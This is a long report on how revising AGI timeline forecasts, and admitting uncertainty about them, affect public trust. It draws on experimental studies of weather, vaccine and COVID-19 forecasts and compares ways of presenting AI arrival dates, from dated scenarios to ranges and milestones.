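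A group can also lose allies because of a missed date. Neva Dell Hunter, a popular psychic in Detroit, shared many of Martin's beliefs but had warned against giving weight to any particular date for the flood. Kelly found that Hunter excluded one of the researchers' observers, who was still posing as a believer, from an important séance in early 1955 because the observer was close to the Laugheads.

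## Does revising a forecast in public cost trust?

A forecaster can lose credibility just by revising a date before it passes. If someone expects AGI in 2028 and later says 2030, critics may call it backtracking even though 2028 hasn't arrived yet.

Forecasters often find it hard to be both consistent and accurate. When they get better information, revising a forecast makes them look inconsistent with their earlier one, but leaving it unchanged means they will probably be wrong.

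Some weather forecasters hold back changes to a forecast for fear of confusing the public. Burgeno and Joslyn give an example in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020). In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of historic, destructive winds on a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was falling, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

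### Changing a snow forecast

Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments with nearly 700 psychology students. For each of 24 imaginary weeks, students read a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday of how much snow would fall on Wednesday, then advised a school whether to close. They were supposed to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost two points if the school closed and six if it stayed open and that much snow fell, and students who kept enough points won cash. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

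| Experiment | Same forecast, right | Changed forecast, right | Same forecast, wrong | Changed forecast, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.29 | 3.10 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

"Right" means that Tuesday's forecast matched the snowfall. Inconsistency lowered trust in all three experiments, but inaccuracy lowered it more. The standardised effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 for inconsistency, and 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79 for inaccuracy.

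The third experiment was the fairest comparison, because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch line. In the first two experiments, only half of the changes crossed it. Changing the forecast reduced trust the most in the third experiment, perhaps because people find it harder to forgive a revision that reverses what they should do.

Forecasters usually have to choose between changing a forecast to make it right and keeping one that will turn out wrong. Students trusted the changed forecast more in all three experiments, but in the third the scores were 3.21 and 3.11, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is little sign that people reward forecasters for updating, but they also give little credit for consistency once the forecast proves wrong.

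Repeated revisions did little extra harm to trust. Students saw six forecasts in a row from the same named company, either all revised or all unchanged, and trust almost never fell as the revised forecasts continued. But each forecast was for a different storm, so no student saw the company revise its forecast for a single storm six times.

The students also learned from the changes. In their own estimates, they gave Tuesday's forecast at least seven times as much weight as Monday's. They also became more cautious when the forecast changed. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% of the time if it had been the same.

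### When revisions raised trust

Real forecasts can change by much more than two inches. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, therefore took their forecasts, with a few alterations, from records of a February 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States. The study's 398 students each made 130 closure decisions, and some forecasts changed by as much as eight inches between Monday and Tuesday.

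This time, students trusted revised forecasts slightly more. Each extra inch of revision cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. Revisions helped most when the final forecast was off by more than three inches. Students who had already seen the forecast change may have been more prepared for it to be wrong.

Half of the students also saw the probability of six inches or more. That half trusted the forecasts a little more overall, with an average rating of 3.99 against 3.82. Each inch of revision cut their odds of giving a lower rating by about 10%, compared with 4% for students who saw only the number of inches.

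Burgeno and Joslyn had predicted that revisions would lower trust, and they suggest several reasons why they didn't. Most of the revisions (61%) raised the forecast, and in 72% of those cases snowfall exceeded even the new forecast, so the change had been in the right direction. Only 31% of revisions crossed the six-inch line. Students may also have taken a revision as a sign that the storm was hard to predict, and so minded a later error less. They did expect a wider range of outcomes after a bigger change. If the direction of the revisions explains the result, it may hold only for storms like this one, and an AI forecaster can't count on each revision being confirmed so quickly.

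### Trust in the forecast and trust in the forecaster

The students rated how much they trusted the forecast to help them decide. Burgeno and Joslyn call this calculative trust, which is confidence based on things like past performance. They distinguish it from relational trust, which depends on what people think of the forecaster's intentions and goals. The ratings wouldn't have shown whether a student who found a snow forecast useful also thought the company behind it was dishonest. AI forecasters need both kinds of trust, because their critics accuse them of seeking attention as well as of forecasting badly.

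People may judge a source more harshly than a forecast. In October 2020, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues gave 300 Canadians and Americans four short passages about COVID-19 (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, 2021). Some read that the guidance or the science had stayed the same, while others read that it had changed, for example that officials first advised against masks and later recommended them.

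Participants who read about changes rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. They rated public health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise and 0.31 points lower for trustworthiness, though the 0.31-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Reminders of change therefore made the experts seem less competent and probably less honest.

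This is compatible with the snow results. The mask guidance told people what to do, and Burgeno and Joslyn suspect that people tolerate changes in advice less than changes in a forecast. The passages about change also implied that the earlier guidance had been wrong, so readers were reacting to inaccuracy as well as inconsistency. An AI forecaster who gives a date and tells people to act on it is also giving advice, and may lose trust in the same way.

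In a second study by Gretton and colleagues, of 1,399 Americans, reminders that guidance had changed lowered people's ratings of public health authorities and made them less willing to protect their health. These effects disappeared when people were first shown a short message explaining that guidance changes because the evidence is improving, and asking them to imagine being a public health authority. The AI 2027 group has likewise reminded readers that it promised to update in both directions, though this helps only with people who saw the promise.

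### Why one revision looks like a trend

A revision may also change what people expect the forecaster to say next. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, tested this in five studies. In the first, Norwegian students read about a fictional climate scientist who had forecast conditions for the year 2100, first in 2000 and again in 2013. All the students saw the same 2013 forecast, but some were told that her 2000 forecast had been lower and others that it had been higher. The students then guessed what she would forecast in ten years. Two more studies repeated the test with other participants and topics.

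| Forecast | Latest figure | Average guess for the next forecast, after a rise | Average guess for the next forecast, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 36.9 cm |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 70% | 75.4% | 62.2% |
| The same, from a scientist (American sample) | 70% | 76.7% | 63.8% |
| The same, from a computer (American sample) | 70% | 69.2% | 59.5% |
| Chance of a given grain harvest | 60% | 65.3% | 48.3% |

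People who see a forecast revised tend to expect another revision in the same direction, which Hohle and Teigen call the trend effect. Between 52% and 88% of people who saw a revision expected this, depending on the group, and very few expected the forecast to stay where it was.

These people were mistaken, because a good forecaster's probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Hohle and Teigen suggest that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. When the scientist raised her forecast from 20 to 40 cm, people reacted as if the sea had risen.

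The trend could even outweigh the current level of risk in people's expectations. In the fifth study, the earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35% in one fictional city and fallen from 60% to 45% in another. People who read about only one city expected the next estimate to be about 40% for the first and 36% for the second, though the second was still in more danger. But the trend didn't clearly change how afraid they were, as the two groups were about equally worried when they imagined living there.

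Participants knew almost nothing about why the forecasts had changed. They may have assumed that the researchers had given them the old figure for a reason, and reading a trend into the change was an easy way to use it. The snow experiments also suggest that the effect is narrower than it looks. In the two where Burgeno and Joslyn could check, no more than 12% of students' snowfall estimates went further than Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change. But those students were predicting the snow, not the next forecast, so people may still expect a forecaster to keep revising in the same direction, even if they don't take their own estimates past the latest forecast.

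In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) tested the limits of people's tendency to expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. The tendency persisted when people thought about reasons for the revision, and even when two different experts had made the two forecasts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that did not fit the trend. For example, people who saw a forecast rise from 60% to 70% no longer expected it to keep rising if they knew it had been 70% before it was 60%.

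The follow-up also found that if the event happened, people judged a forecast that had fallen from 50% to 40% less accurate than one that had always been 40%. That seems unfair, because under the Brier score a 40% forecast gets the same penalty, 0.36, whatever came before it. The earlier 50% forecast would have got a penalty of only 0.25, so the forecaster who changed had the better record overall. Someone who moves away from a correct date may therefore get less credit than someone who was never close to it.

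Two forecasters with different probabilities also seemed to agree more when they revised them in the same direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland have usually moved their dates in the same direction since *AI 2027* came out, so readers may not notice how far apart those dates still are.

### Reversed COVID-19 projections

In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 adults to study how Americans reacted to uncertain models of the pandemic, as Cornell reported in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). They asked participants whether they supported using the models to decide on lockdowns and reopening, and whether they supported science in general.

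According to *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020), messages that played down uncertainty initially worked. Stressing the most alarming projections and the consequences of ignoring them raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. These messages were also more persuasive than ones that acknowledged uncertainty.

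But trust in science was lower when projections were reversed. Kriner told Dolan that playing down uncertainty can rally support in the short term but may do harm later, when new data conflict with the old claims. Losing trust in science is more serious than a lower rating for one snow forecast, because it could also reduce trust in people who never made the projection. This is a warning mainly for forecasters who sound certain. Someone who gave a wide range from the start might lose less trust by revising the forecast within it.

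Who criticised the models also mattered. After people read a quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, criticising the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%, and support for science also fell. Criticism from Republicans had little effect overall, but it seemed to raise support for the models among Democrats.

Kreps and Kriner think this is because the public expected Republicans to attack the models but was surprised by criticism from a Democrat. Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because Republican governors who broke with their party to support COVID-19 science should also have surprised people, and their support didn't affect confidence either.

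### From 2028 to 2030 and back to 2027

Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI moves from 2028 to 2030 and then to 2027, much as the AI 2027 group's dates moved later and then earlier again. If people treat AI dates like snow forecasts, most will pay attention to 2027 and largely forget the other two. They will also correctly conclude that the date is very uncertain. The two changes might slightly raise or lower their trust in the forecast, but trust would probably fall more if 2027 passed without AGI.

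Revisions should matter most to people whose decisions they reverse, such as a funder who would start a three-year safety project if the forecast date was 2030 but not if it was 2027. Inconsistency reduced trust most in the third snow experiment, where every revision crossed the threshold for closing a school.

Readers' expectations for the next forecast would depend on which earlier dates they had seen. Someone who saw only the move from 2028 to 2030 might expect the next date to be about 2032. They would be partly right, but for the wrong reason, since an honest median tends to move later as years pass without AGI. Someone who saw only the move from 2030 to 2027 would expect an even earlier date. Another three-year step would lead to 2024, which has passed, so this reader might decide that AGI is about to arrive or already here.

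A reader who saw all three dates would see no consistent trend. If the 2019 result applies, that reader wouldn't expect the next change to go in any particular direction. This is a good reason to show every earlier date alongside a new one, even though doing so makes the reversal more obvious.

Kreps and Kriner's results suggest that the damage to trust would depend on how certain the first date sounded, and that it could spread to other people who warn about AI.

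Their results also suggest that an attack from Gary Marcus would do little harm, because people expect him to be sceptical, while criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky could do much more. The comparison is loose, though, because Americans know a governor's party, but many have never heard of Marcus or Yudkowsky and wouldn't know whose criticism should surprise them.

People may also accept a later date more readily than an earlier one. Peralta and Scott (2021) studied how people responded to updates of the leading model of COVID-19 deaths in *Cognitive Dissonance in the Use of Scientific Estimates*. People favoured the model's forecasts when they were more optimistic, and current conditions influenced their precautions more than the projections did. By analogy, someone who fears AGI might welcome the move to 2030 and doubt the move back to 2027, while an investor hoping for AGI might do the opposite.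 AI's current abilities might persuade both more than either date.

None of these predictions has been tested for AI timelines, since the experiments were about snow, climate, natural hazards and a pandemic. The biggest gap is how people judge a forecaster who reverses direction on a single distant event. They might think the forecaster is following the evidence, or that the forecaster has no idea. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to see only the 2027 date, the change from 2030 to 2027, or all three dates, then asking separately how competent and how honest the forecaster seems. Another group could first read that the date was likely to move in both directions.

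## Does admitting uncertainty protect a forecaster who turns out wrong?

Forecasters who publish a probability or a range of dates admit in advance that any single date may be wrong. To find out whether this admission protects them, researchers have to measure trust twice, once when people read the forecast and again when they know the outcome. Most experiments take only the first measurement.

### When people first read the forecast

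On average, admitting uncertainty makes almost no difference to trust in the source at first. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Of those studies, 23 also found no effect individually.

The kind of uncertainty matters a little. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, showed 2,247 Americans a news article about a newly discovered threat to farm workers, which came from climate change, food-labelling laws or vibrating machinery. One version mentioned no uncertainty. The others included one of four statements:

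- Much was still unknown.
- The harm lay somewhere in a numerical range, from 5% to 22%.
- Future research might change the finding.
- Some experts disagreed.

Readers could tell these statements of uncertainty apart, but most had no reliable effect. Only mentioning expert disagreement clearly did harm. In the climate article, it lowered belief in the claim by about 0.2 standard deviations and the source's credibility by about 0.25, compared with the version that mentioned no uncertainty. In the food-labelling article, it made no reliable difference.

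This is awkward for AI forecasters, because experts' AGI forecasts differ by decades. A forecaster can express their own uncertainty as a range, which did no harm in this experiment. But a fair news story will also quote someone who expects AGI 20 years later than the forecaster does, so readers will hear about the disagreement too.

Vague wording can also reduce trust. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in COVID-19 statistics but not in their source. Saying only that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

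### Readers who already fear or dismiss AI

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what they believed about a disputed subject, then showed each person a statement from an unnamed scientific institute that either supported or contradicted that belief. Some statements admitted uncertainty and gave a reason for it.

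The first study (601 people) was about whether COVID-19 vaccines could cause facial paralysis, and the second (1,001 people) was about whether hurricanes had become more frequent. The table shows how much admitting uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, calculated from the published regressions. "Doubtful" readers are one standard deviation below average in how well the statement fitted their beliefs, and "sympathetic" readers are one standard deviation above.

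| | Doubtful readers | Sympathetic readers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information, vaccines | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Trust in the source, vaccines | +0.34 | −0.18 |
| Trust in the information, hurricanes | +0.42 | −0.38 |
| Trust in the source, hurricanes | +0.53 | −0.29 |

If people respond to AI forecasts in the same way, a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 but admits to being unsure will gain trust among people who dismiss AI risk and lose some among people who already fear it. A sceptic who expects AGI no earlier than 2060 and admits the same would gain trust among those who fear AI risk and lose some among those who dismiss it. Hedging would therefore help forecasters most with the people who are hardest to persuade, but they would lose some trust among their supporters.

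People can trust a forecaster more without agreeing with them. Admitting uncertainty made people less likely to believe the institute's report that hurricanes had increased, whatever they had thought before. Someone who dismisses AI risk might come to respect a forecaster who hedges and still not expect AGI any sooner.

The effects on the general public would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Dries and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with strong views, and those in the middle trusted both kinds of statement about equally. The institute also had no name, whereas many readers will already have an opinion of Anthropic or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

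### After bad news

For *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns asked 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020 to imagine being offered a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read only that it was 90% effective. Others also read that the true figure was very likely between 83% and 97%, and some of these got an explanation of why nobody could be exact. Later in the survey, everyone was told that the vaccine had turned out to be 83% effective, the bottom of the range.

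| What people had read | Less effective than expected | About as expected | More effective than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 11% | 6% |
| 90%, with a range | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 90%, with a range and an explanation | 57% | 32% | 11% |

At first, people who saw the range were just as willing to be vaccinated as people who saw only the single figure. After the bad news, those who had seen the range were more willing. A parallel test, in which the vaccine's side effects turned out to be more common than estimated, gave a similar but weaker result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

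Even so, about six in ten people who had seen the range said 83% was worse than expected, although the range included it. They seem to have remembered the 90%. A forecaster who gives a median of 2030 and a range of 2027 to 2050 should expect many people to say the forecast was wrong if the predicted AI arrives in 2045.

Stedtnitz and colleagues asked about the vaccine, not about the people who had made the estimate. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, measured trust in the source. Its 800 participants read a health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, then learned that new data had shown one. Their trust in the authority fell less if its first statement had admitted uncertainty.

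*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial on vaccine announcements, adds that sounding certain can help at first but do damage later if the certainty wasn't justified. Campaigners who put a year in a headline without mentioning the uncertainty are risking the same later damage for the same early benefit.

The delayed benefit of admitting uncertainty also appears in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, in which people received advice from an artificial agent that then made a mistake. Before the mistake, stating uncertainty made no significant difference to how much people trusted the agent. Afterwards, people trusted the agent 0.43 points more if it had stated its uncertainty.

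### When the errors keep coming

Each of these experiments contained one piece of bad news, but a road-salting experiment that Susan Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012 tested what happens when forecasts are often wrong. In a task much like the one in LeClerc's study of false alarms, 284 students decided whether to salt the roads on each of 120 nights. Some saw only a temperature forecast or advice on what to do, while others also saw the chance of freezing. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

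Students who got the better forecasts first made worse decisions when the errors doubled. Their choices became about $250 a night more costly if they could see the chance of freezing and about $360 more costly if they couldn't, so seeing the probabilities helped protect their decisions. Students who saw the probabilities also trusted the forecasts more throughout, but their trust fell by about as much as everyone else's when the errors grew.

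Seeing the probability did not significantly improve decisions or trust among students who got the worse forecasts first. Even when these students later got the better forecasts, they rated their trust at 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 among students who had started with the better forecasts.

These results may differ from the vaccine results because LeClerc's students rated the forecasts, while Dries and colleagues asked about the authority itself.

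The order of the errors may be more worrying for people who warn about AI. Many members of the public know of only one dated AI forecast, *AI 2027*. If its date passes without the events it predicted, they will be like the students who saw the bad forecasts first, and stating a probability carefully may do little to make the next warning credible to them.

### Words, single numbers and ranges

Forecasters can express the same uncertainty in words or in numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out in *When unlikely outcomes occur* that if "unlikely" means a 20% chance, unlikely events will still happen one time in five. When an unlikely event happened in their experiments, forecasters who had given a number, either a single figure or a range, kept the most credibility. The choice seems to matter only once people know the outcome. Before that, words, numbers and a mixture of the two did equally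 well in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*.

Collins and Mandel (2019) found in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that the advantage of numbers over words depends on the outcome. The table applies their results to AGI.

| Forecast | Outcome | Better for credibility |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has a low chance of arriving in 2027 | It arrives | Numbers |
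| AGI has a low chance of arriving in 2027 | It doesn't arrive | Words |
| AGI has a high chance of arriving by 2035 | Either | No difference |

A likely explanation is that "unlikely" makes people picture the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" makes them picture it happening. A forecast then seems right when the outcome matches what they pictured. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, then by their own estimate it probably won't, and if it doesn't, their forecast will look worse than if they had called it "unlikely".

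Forecasters should still give a number, because "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, and a funder or an official would plan very differently for the two. A forecaster could state both probabilities, saying that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 80% chance of not arriving that year.

### The limits of hedging

A forecaster could avoid being wrong by saying that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2200, but nobody could plan around that forecast. Statisticians have a scoring rule that penalises wide ranges. For a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

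In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) was a little over three years wide, ending in April 2030. Lifland's was about 43 years wide, ending in October 2070. If a range is penalized one point for each year of its width and ten points for each year it misses by, and the AC arrives in April 2032, Kokotajlo's range will have missed by two years and have a penalty of about 23. Lifland's will have included the date but have a penalty of about 43. Lifland's range scores better only if the AC arrives after about April 2034. His range may honestly reflect how unsure he is, but it is less likely to embarrass him partly because it rules out fewer dates.

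Caveats also protect a forecaster only among people who see them. Gustafson and Rice note that journalists often make scientific findings sound more certain than they are, sometimes to keep a story simple. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues found that hedged messages about science spread less online (*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, 2024), which fits the lower visibility of hedged climate predictions.

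By the earlier trust calculation, a year without the predicted event should cut trust from 50% to 44% among people who saw a 20% forecast, but to 9% among those who heard it as 90%. If only a fifth of the audience saw the 20% figure and the rest heard 90%, average trust would fall to 16%, and the hedge would have protected the forecaster's reputation only with that fifth.

The timing of a caveat also matters. Charlotte Dries, who led the vaccine study, said in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that people may be less likely to think a communicator incompetent or dishonest if they heard from the start that the evidence could change. A caveat that first appears after a forecast fails can't set that expectation, and it sounds like the excuses Tetlock heard from his experts. The AI Futures Project added its paragraph about modal years to *AI 2027* late, but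 more than two years before the end of 2027, so nobody could fairly call it an excuse if that year turns out to be uneventful.

Opponents can also use a forecaster's stated uncertainty to undermine the warning. A company that wants to avoid regulation could quote the forecaster's 35% chance of "later or never" and leave out the rest. Dries acknowledged this danger to Undark, since some groups have used scientific uncertainty to spread distrust of climate research. She still thinks scientists should admit uncertainty, because they should aim to deserve trust and not simply to win it.

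### An experiment on AGI dates

Studies about vaccines, hurricanes and frost are imperfect guides to AGI forecasts, but researchers could test reactions to AGI dates directly with a two-stage experiment like the one by Stedtnitz and colleagues. All participants would read the same forecast from the same person, with the same definition of AGI, but its presentation would vary. The forecast would be the invented one from the start of this report, in which 2027 is the most likely year but has only a 20% chance.

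| Version | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Certain | AGI will arrive in 2027 |
| Bare year | A scenario titled "AGI 2027" |
| Words | AGI is unlikely in 2027, but it could arrive then |
| One number | AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 |
| Both halves | AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and an 80% chance of not arriving then |
| Full forecast | The chance for each year to 2031, the median of 2030 and the 35% chance of "later or never" |

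The first two versions need separate groups. Dries and colleagues complain in their review that some studies compared stated uncertainty with a claim of certainty, and others with a message that didn't mention uncertainty.

Before reading, participants would say how soon they expected AGI and how dangerous they thought it would be, so that researchers could compare people who fear AI with people who dismiss it. Afterwards, participants would rate the forecaster's competence and honesty separately, and say whether they would support a particular safety law.

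In the second stage, participants would learn that 2027 had ended without AGI and answer the same questions again. Before answering, half of the "bare year" group would read an explanation from the forecaster that 2027 had only ever been the most likely year, which would show whether a late caveat helps or sounds like an excuse. Everyone would then read two warnings about 2030, one from the same forecaster and one from a stranger, to test whether any loss of trust extends to the forecaster's later warnings and to other people's.

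Researchers could run the first stage in January 2027 and the second in January 2028, so that participants live through the year instead of imagining it. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions requires about 400 people in each group. Six groups would need 2,400 people in the second stage, and therefore 3,600 in the first if a third dropped out. Splitting the "bare year" group or comparing fearful with dismissive readers would require more people.

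AGI might arrive, or people might disagree about whether it had, leaving no clear miss to study. A quicker study could randomly assign people to imagine a quiet year, AGI's arrival or a disputed near miss. It would need 7,200 participants, with 400 for each combination of version and outcome.

If admitting uncertainty protects forecasters, the groups should trust the forecaster about equally at first and differ after a quiet year, with trust falling furthest in the "certain" group. If Collins and Mandel's results apply to AGI, the "words" group should end up more trusting than the "one number" group. The most useful comparison would then be between the "words" and "both halves" groups. If the "both halves" group stayed as trusting as the "words" group, forecasters could publish an exact probability without losing extra trust after a quiet year.

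## Which ways of presenting an arrival date stand up best?

Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing ways to present an AGI date, so anyone choosing between them has to combine judgement with findings from other subjects, namely vaccines and snow. A forecaster's credibility is most at risk if a year that people associate with the forecast passes without AGI, or if AGI arrives well before people were told to expect it.

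### One dated story

*AI 2027* is the best-known dated scenario, and its main advantage is that people can check it. Kokotajlo had tried the format in a rougher story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He and his colleagues concede that the story got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and AI that reasons step by step. They cite this record as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. That is a fair argument, and he couldn't have made it if he had predicted only "major progress", which is too vague to check.

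A scenario with a year in its title loses more credibility than any other format if that year passes without the predicted events. The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier since April 2025, but the title is fixed. In *broad timelines*, written in March 2026, Toby Ord expected some people to be dismissed when 2027 came, because so many outlets had reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

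If AI arrives early, a story with a near date will have the year roughly right, but people may have prepared for the wrong events. In *AI 2027*, one company stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals. A government that had planned for a single leading company would be poorly prepared if four companies reached the same point in the same month. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and nobody would expect such a prediction to be right about individual battles.

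### Several stories with different dates

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, later wrote *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) over three Sundays and posted it almost unedited to encourage other people to try. In the story, AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder in 2032. In one branch, superintelligence follows within months, and the United States wins the race but loses control of its AI. In the other, superintelligence takes about 18 months, and China wins and keeps control.

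Dean had to add a disclaimer that he doesn't think China is any more likely to prevent a takeover. The two branches differ in the speed of progress, the type of AI and the winning country, so a reader can't tell which difference led to which ending. More branches would help, but few people would read them all.

The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040*, a scenario with an even later year in its title. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The project calls the story "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is a goal.

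The three stories together give a more honest picture than any one of them, because they show that a small group of people who know each other can take very different dates seriously. Readers who see only the titles may conclude that the forecasters have pushed their forecast back from 2027 to 2032 and then to 2040, and the experiments on revised forecasts suggest that these readers would expect the next date to be later still.

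An uneventful 2027 wouldn't count against Dean's story, and readers wouldn't have to wait until 2032 to judge it. In the story, for example, by late 2028 the four leading American AI companies together earn more than $1 trillion a year and unemployment is 5%. The story would be badly wrong if the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrived in 2027, because in it companies spend that year competing for users whose feedback will improve their products.

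A plan can also miss its dates for political reasons. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that it seems to assume political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. If they haven't, the plan will have failed even if the forecast behind it was right.

### Early, middle and late years

A forecaster can instead give the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival. Lifland and colleagues did this in August 2026. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the group, gave January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050 for the Automated Coder (AC).

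Ord thinks most people's dates should be spread at least this widely. Well-informed people disagree about AI timelines by decades, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume they see more clearly than nearly everyone who disagrees. Between equally informed people, that assumption is wrong about half the time. Most of these experts are also very unsure of their own estimates. Ord looked at a set of leading estimates from 2023 and found that each had at least 50 years between a 10% chance of transformative AI and a 90% chance. He concludes that people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones.

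His own median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. In August 2026 he gave the podcaster Robert Wiblin the same median, but said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

The weak point in Ord's argument is its assumption that people are equally informed. METR's staff saw evidence inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 that outsiders can't see. A reader who trusts METR has reason to give its findings extra weight and narrow the range. Ord published his essay before METR's report, so he couldn't take it into account.

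Ord's range ends in 2126, so hardly any year that passes without an arrival could embarrass him, but an early arrival could. If AI that meets his definition appears in 2027, he will have given it less than a 10% chance, because he spread his probability over a century. The AI 2027 group, which gives a 35–65% chance that AGI, by its own measure, arrives before 2028, would look much better.

The usual complaint about ranges is that nobody can act on them. Ord's answer is to translate them into periods that matter to the listener. He took Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 and divided it by American presidential terms:

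| When AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A senator can see from this that the next president is more likely than the current one to face AGI, and that planning for only one of their terms would be a mistake, which few people would infer from a single date such as "2030".

Ord suggested saying in conversation that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is short enough to repeat, and nobody could call it wrong in 2028. But "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%, and an official who heard it might reasonably do nothing until the 2030s. Adding one number, such as "a one-in-four chance before 2030", would fix most of that.

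Giving a range has more experimental support than any other format. People who had seen a range for a vaccine's effectiveness took bad news better, although many still remembered only the middle figure. PreventionWeb describes a climate experiment in which scientists could gain credibility by giving a likely range of outcomes, but could lose that gain if they added that nobody could measure the full extent of the consequences. An AI forecaster who gives a range and then stresses that the future is unknowable may lose the same benefit.

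### A warning with no date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is easier to foresee what superintelligence would do than when someone will build it. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, says that nobody knows, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. It also says that people can't even agree on what AI can already do. In May 2025 the *New York Times* repeated a claim that there was no hard evidence AI could recognise irony, months after tests had shown that it often could.

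This approach gives critics no specific year to check. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and one critic has pointed out that such a halt makes little sense unless AGI might arrive fairly soon. Their demand therefore implies a date even though their warning doesn't give one, so each year that passes without AGI should still lower a listener's trust a little.

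Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for AI's arrival. If it arrives early, they will have been right, but their warning won't have helped anyone choose between a three-year project and a five-year one. They also don't answer the common objection that AI is not yet a threat, because an undated warning gives people no reason to think AI will soon become one.

Vague words about time are worse than saying nothing about it, because the forecaster still risks being wrong about timing but gives listeners no date to plan with. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Nobody can say exactly when "the very near term" ends, but it will plainly be over by 2030.

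### Milestones with planned responses

A forecaster can name an event instead of a year and say what should happen when it occurs. For example, Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND review that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI either can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

They also want different evidence to trigger different policies. Safety and security rules should depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can depend on measured job losses. That seems sensible, because a dangerous ability may do harm long before it affects employment figures.

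A forecaster who ties warnings to milestones rather than dates loses almost no reputation if a year passes and no milestone has been reached. Their reputation is at risk only if a milestone is reached and the danger doesn't follow. That failure would be much more informative than a passed date, because it would be evidence against the claim that the ability is dangerous.

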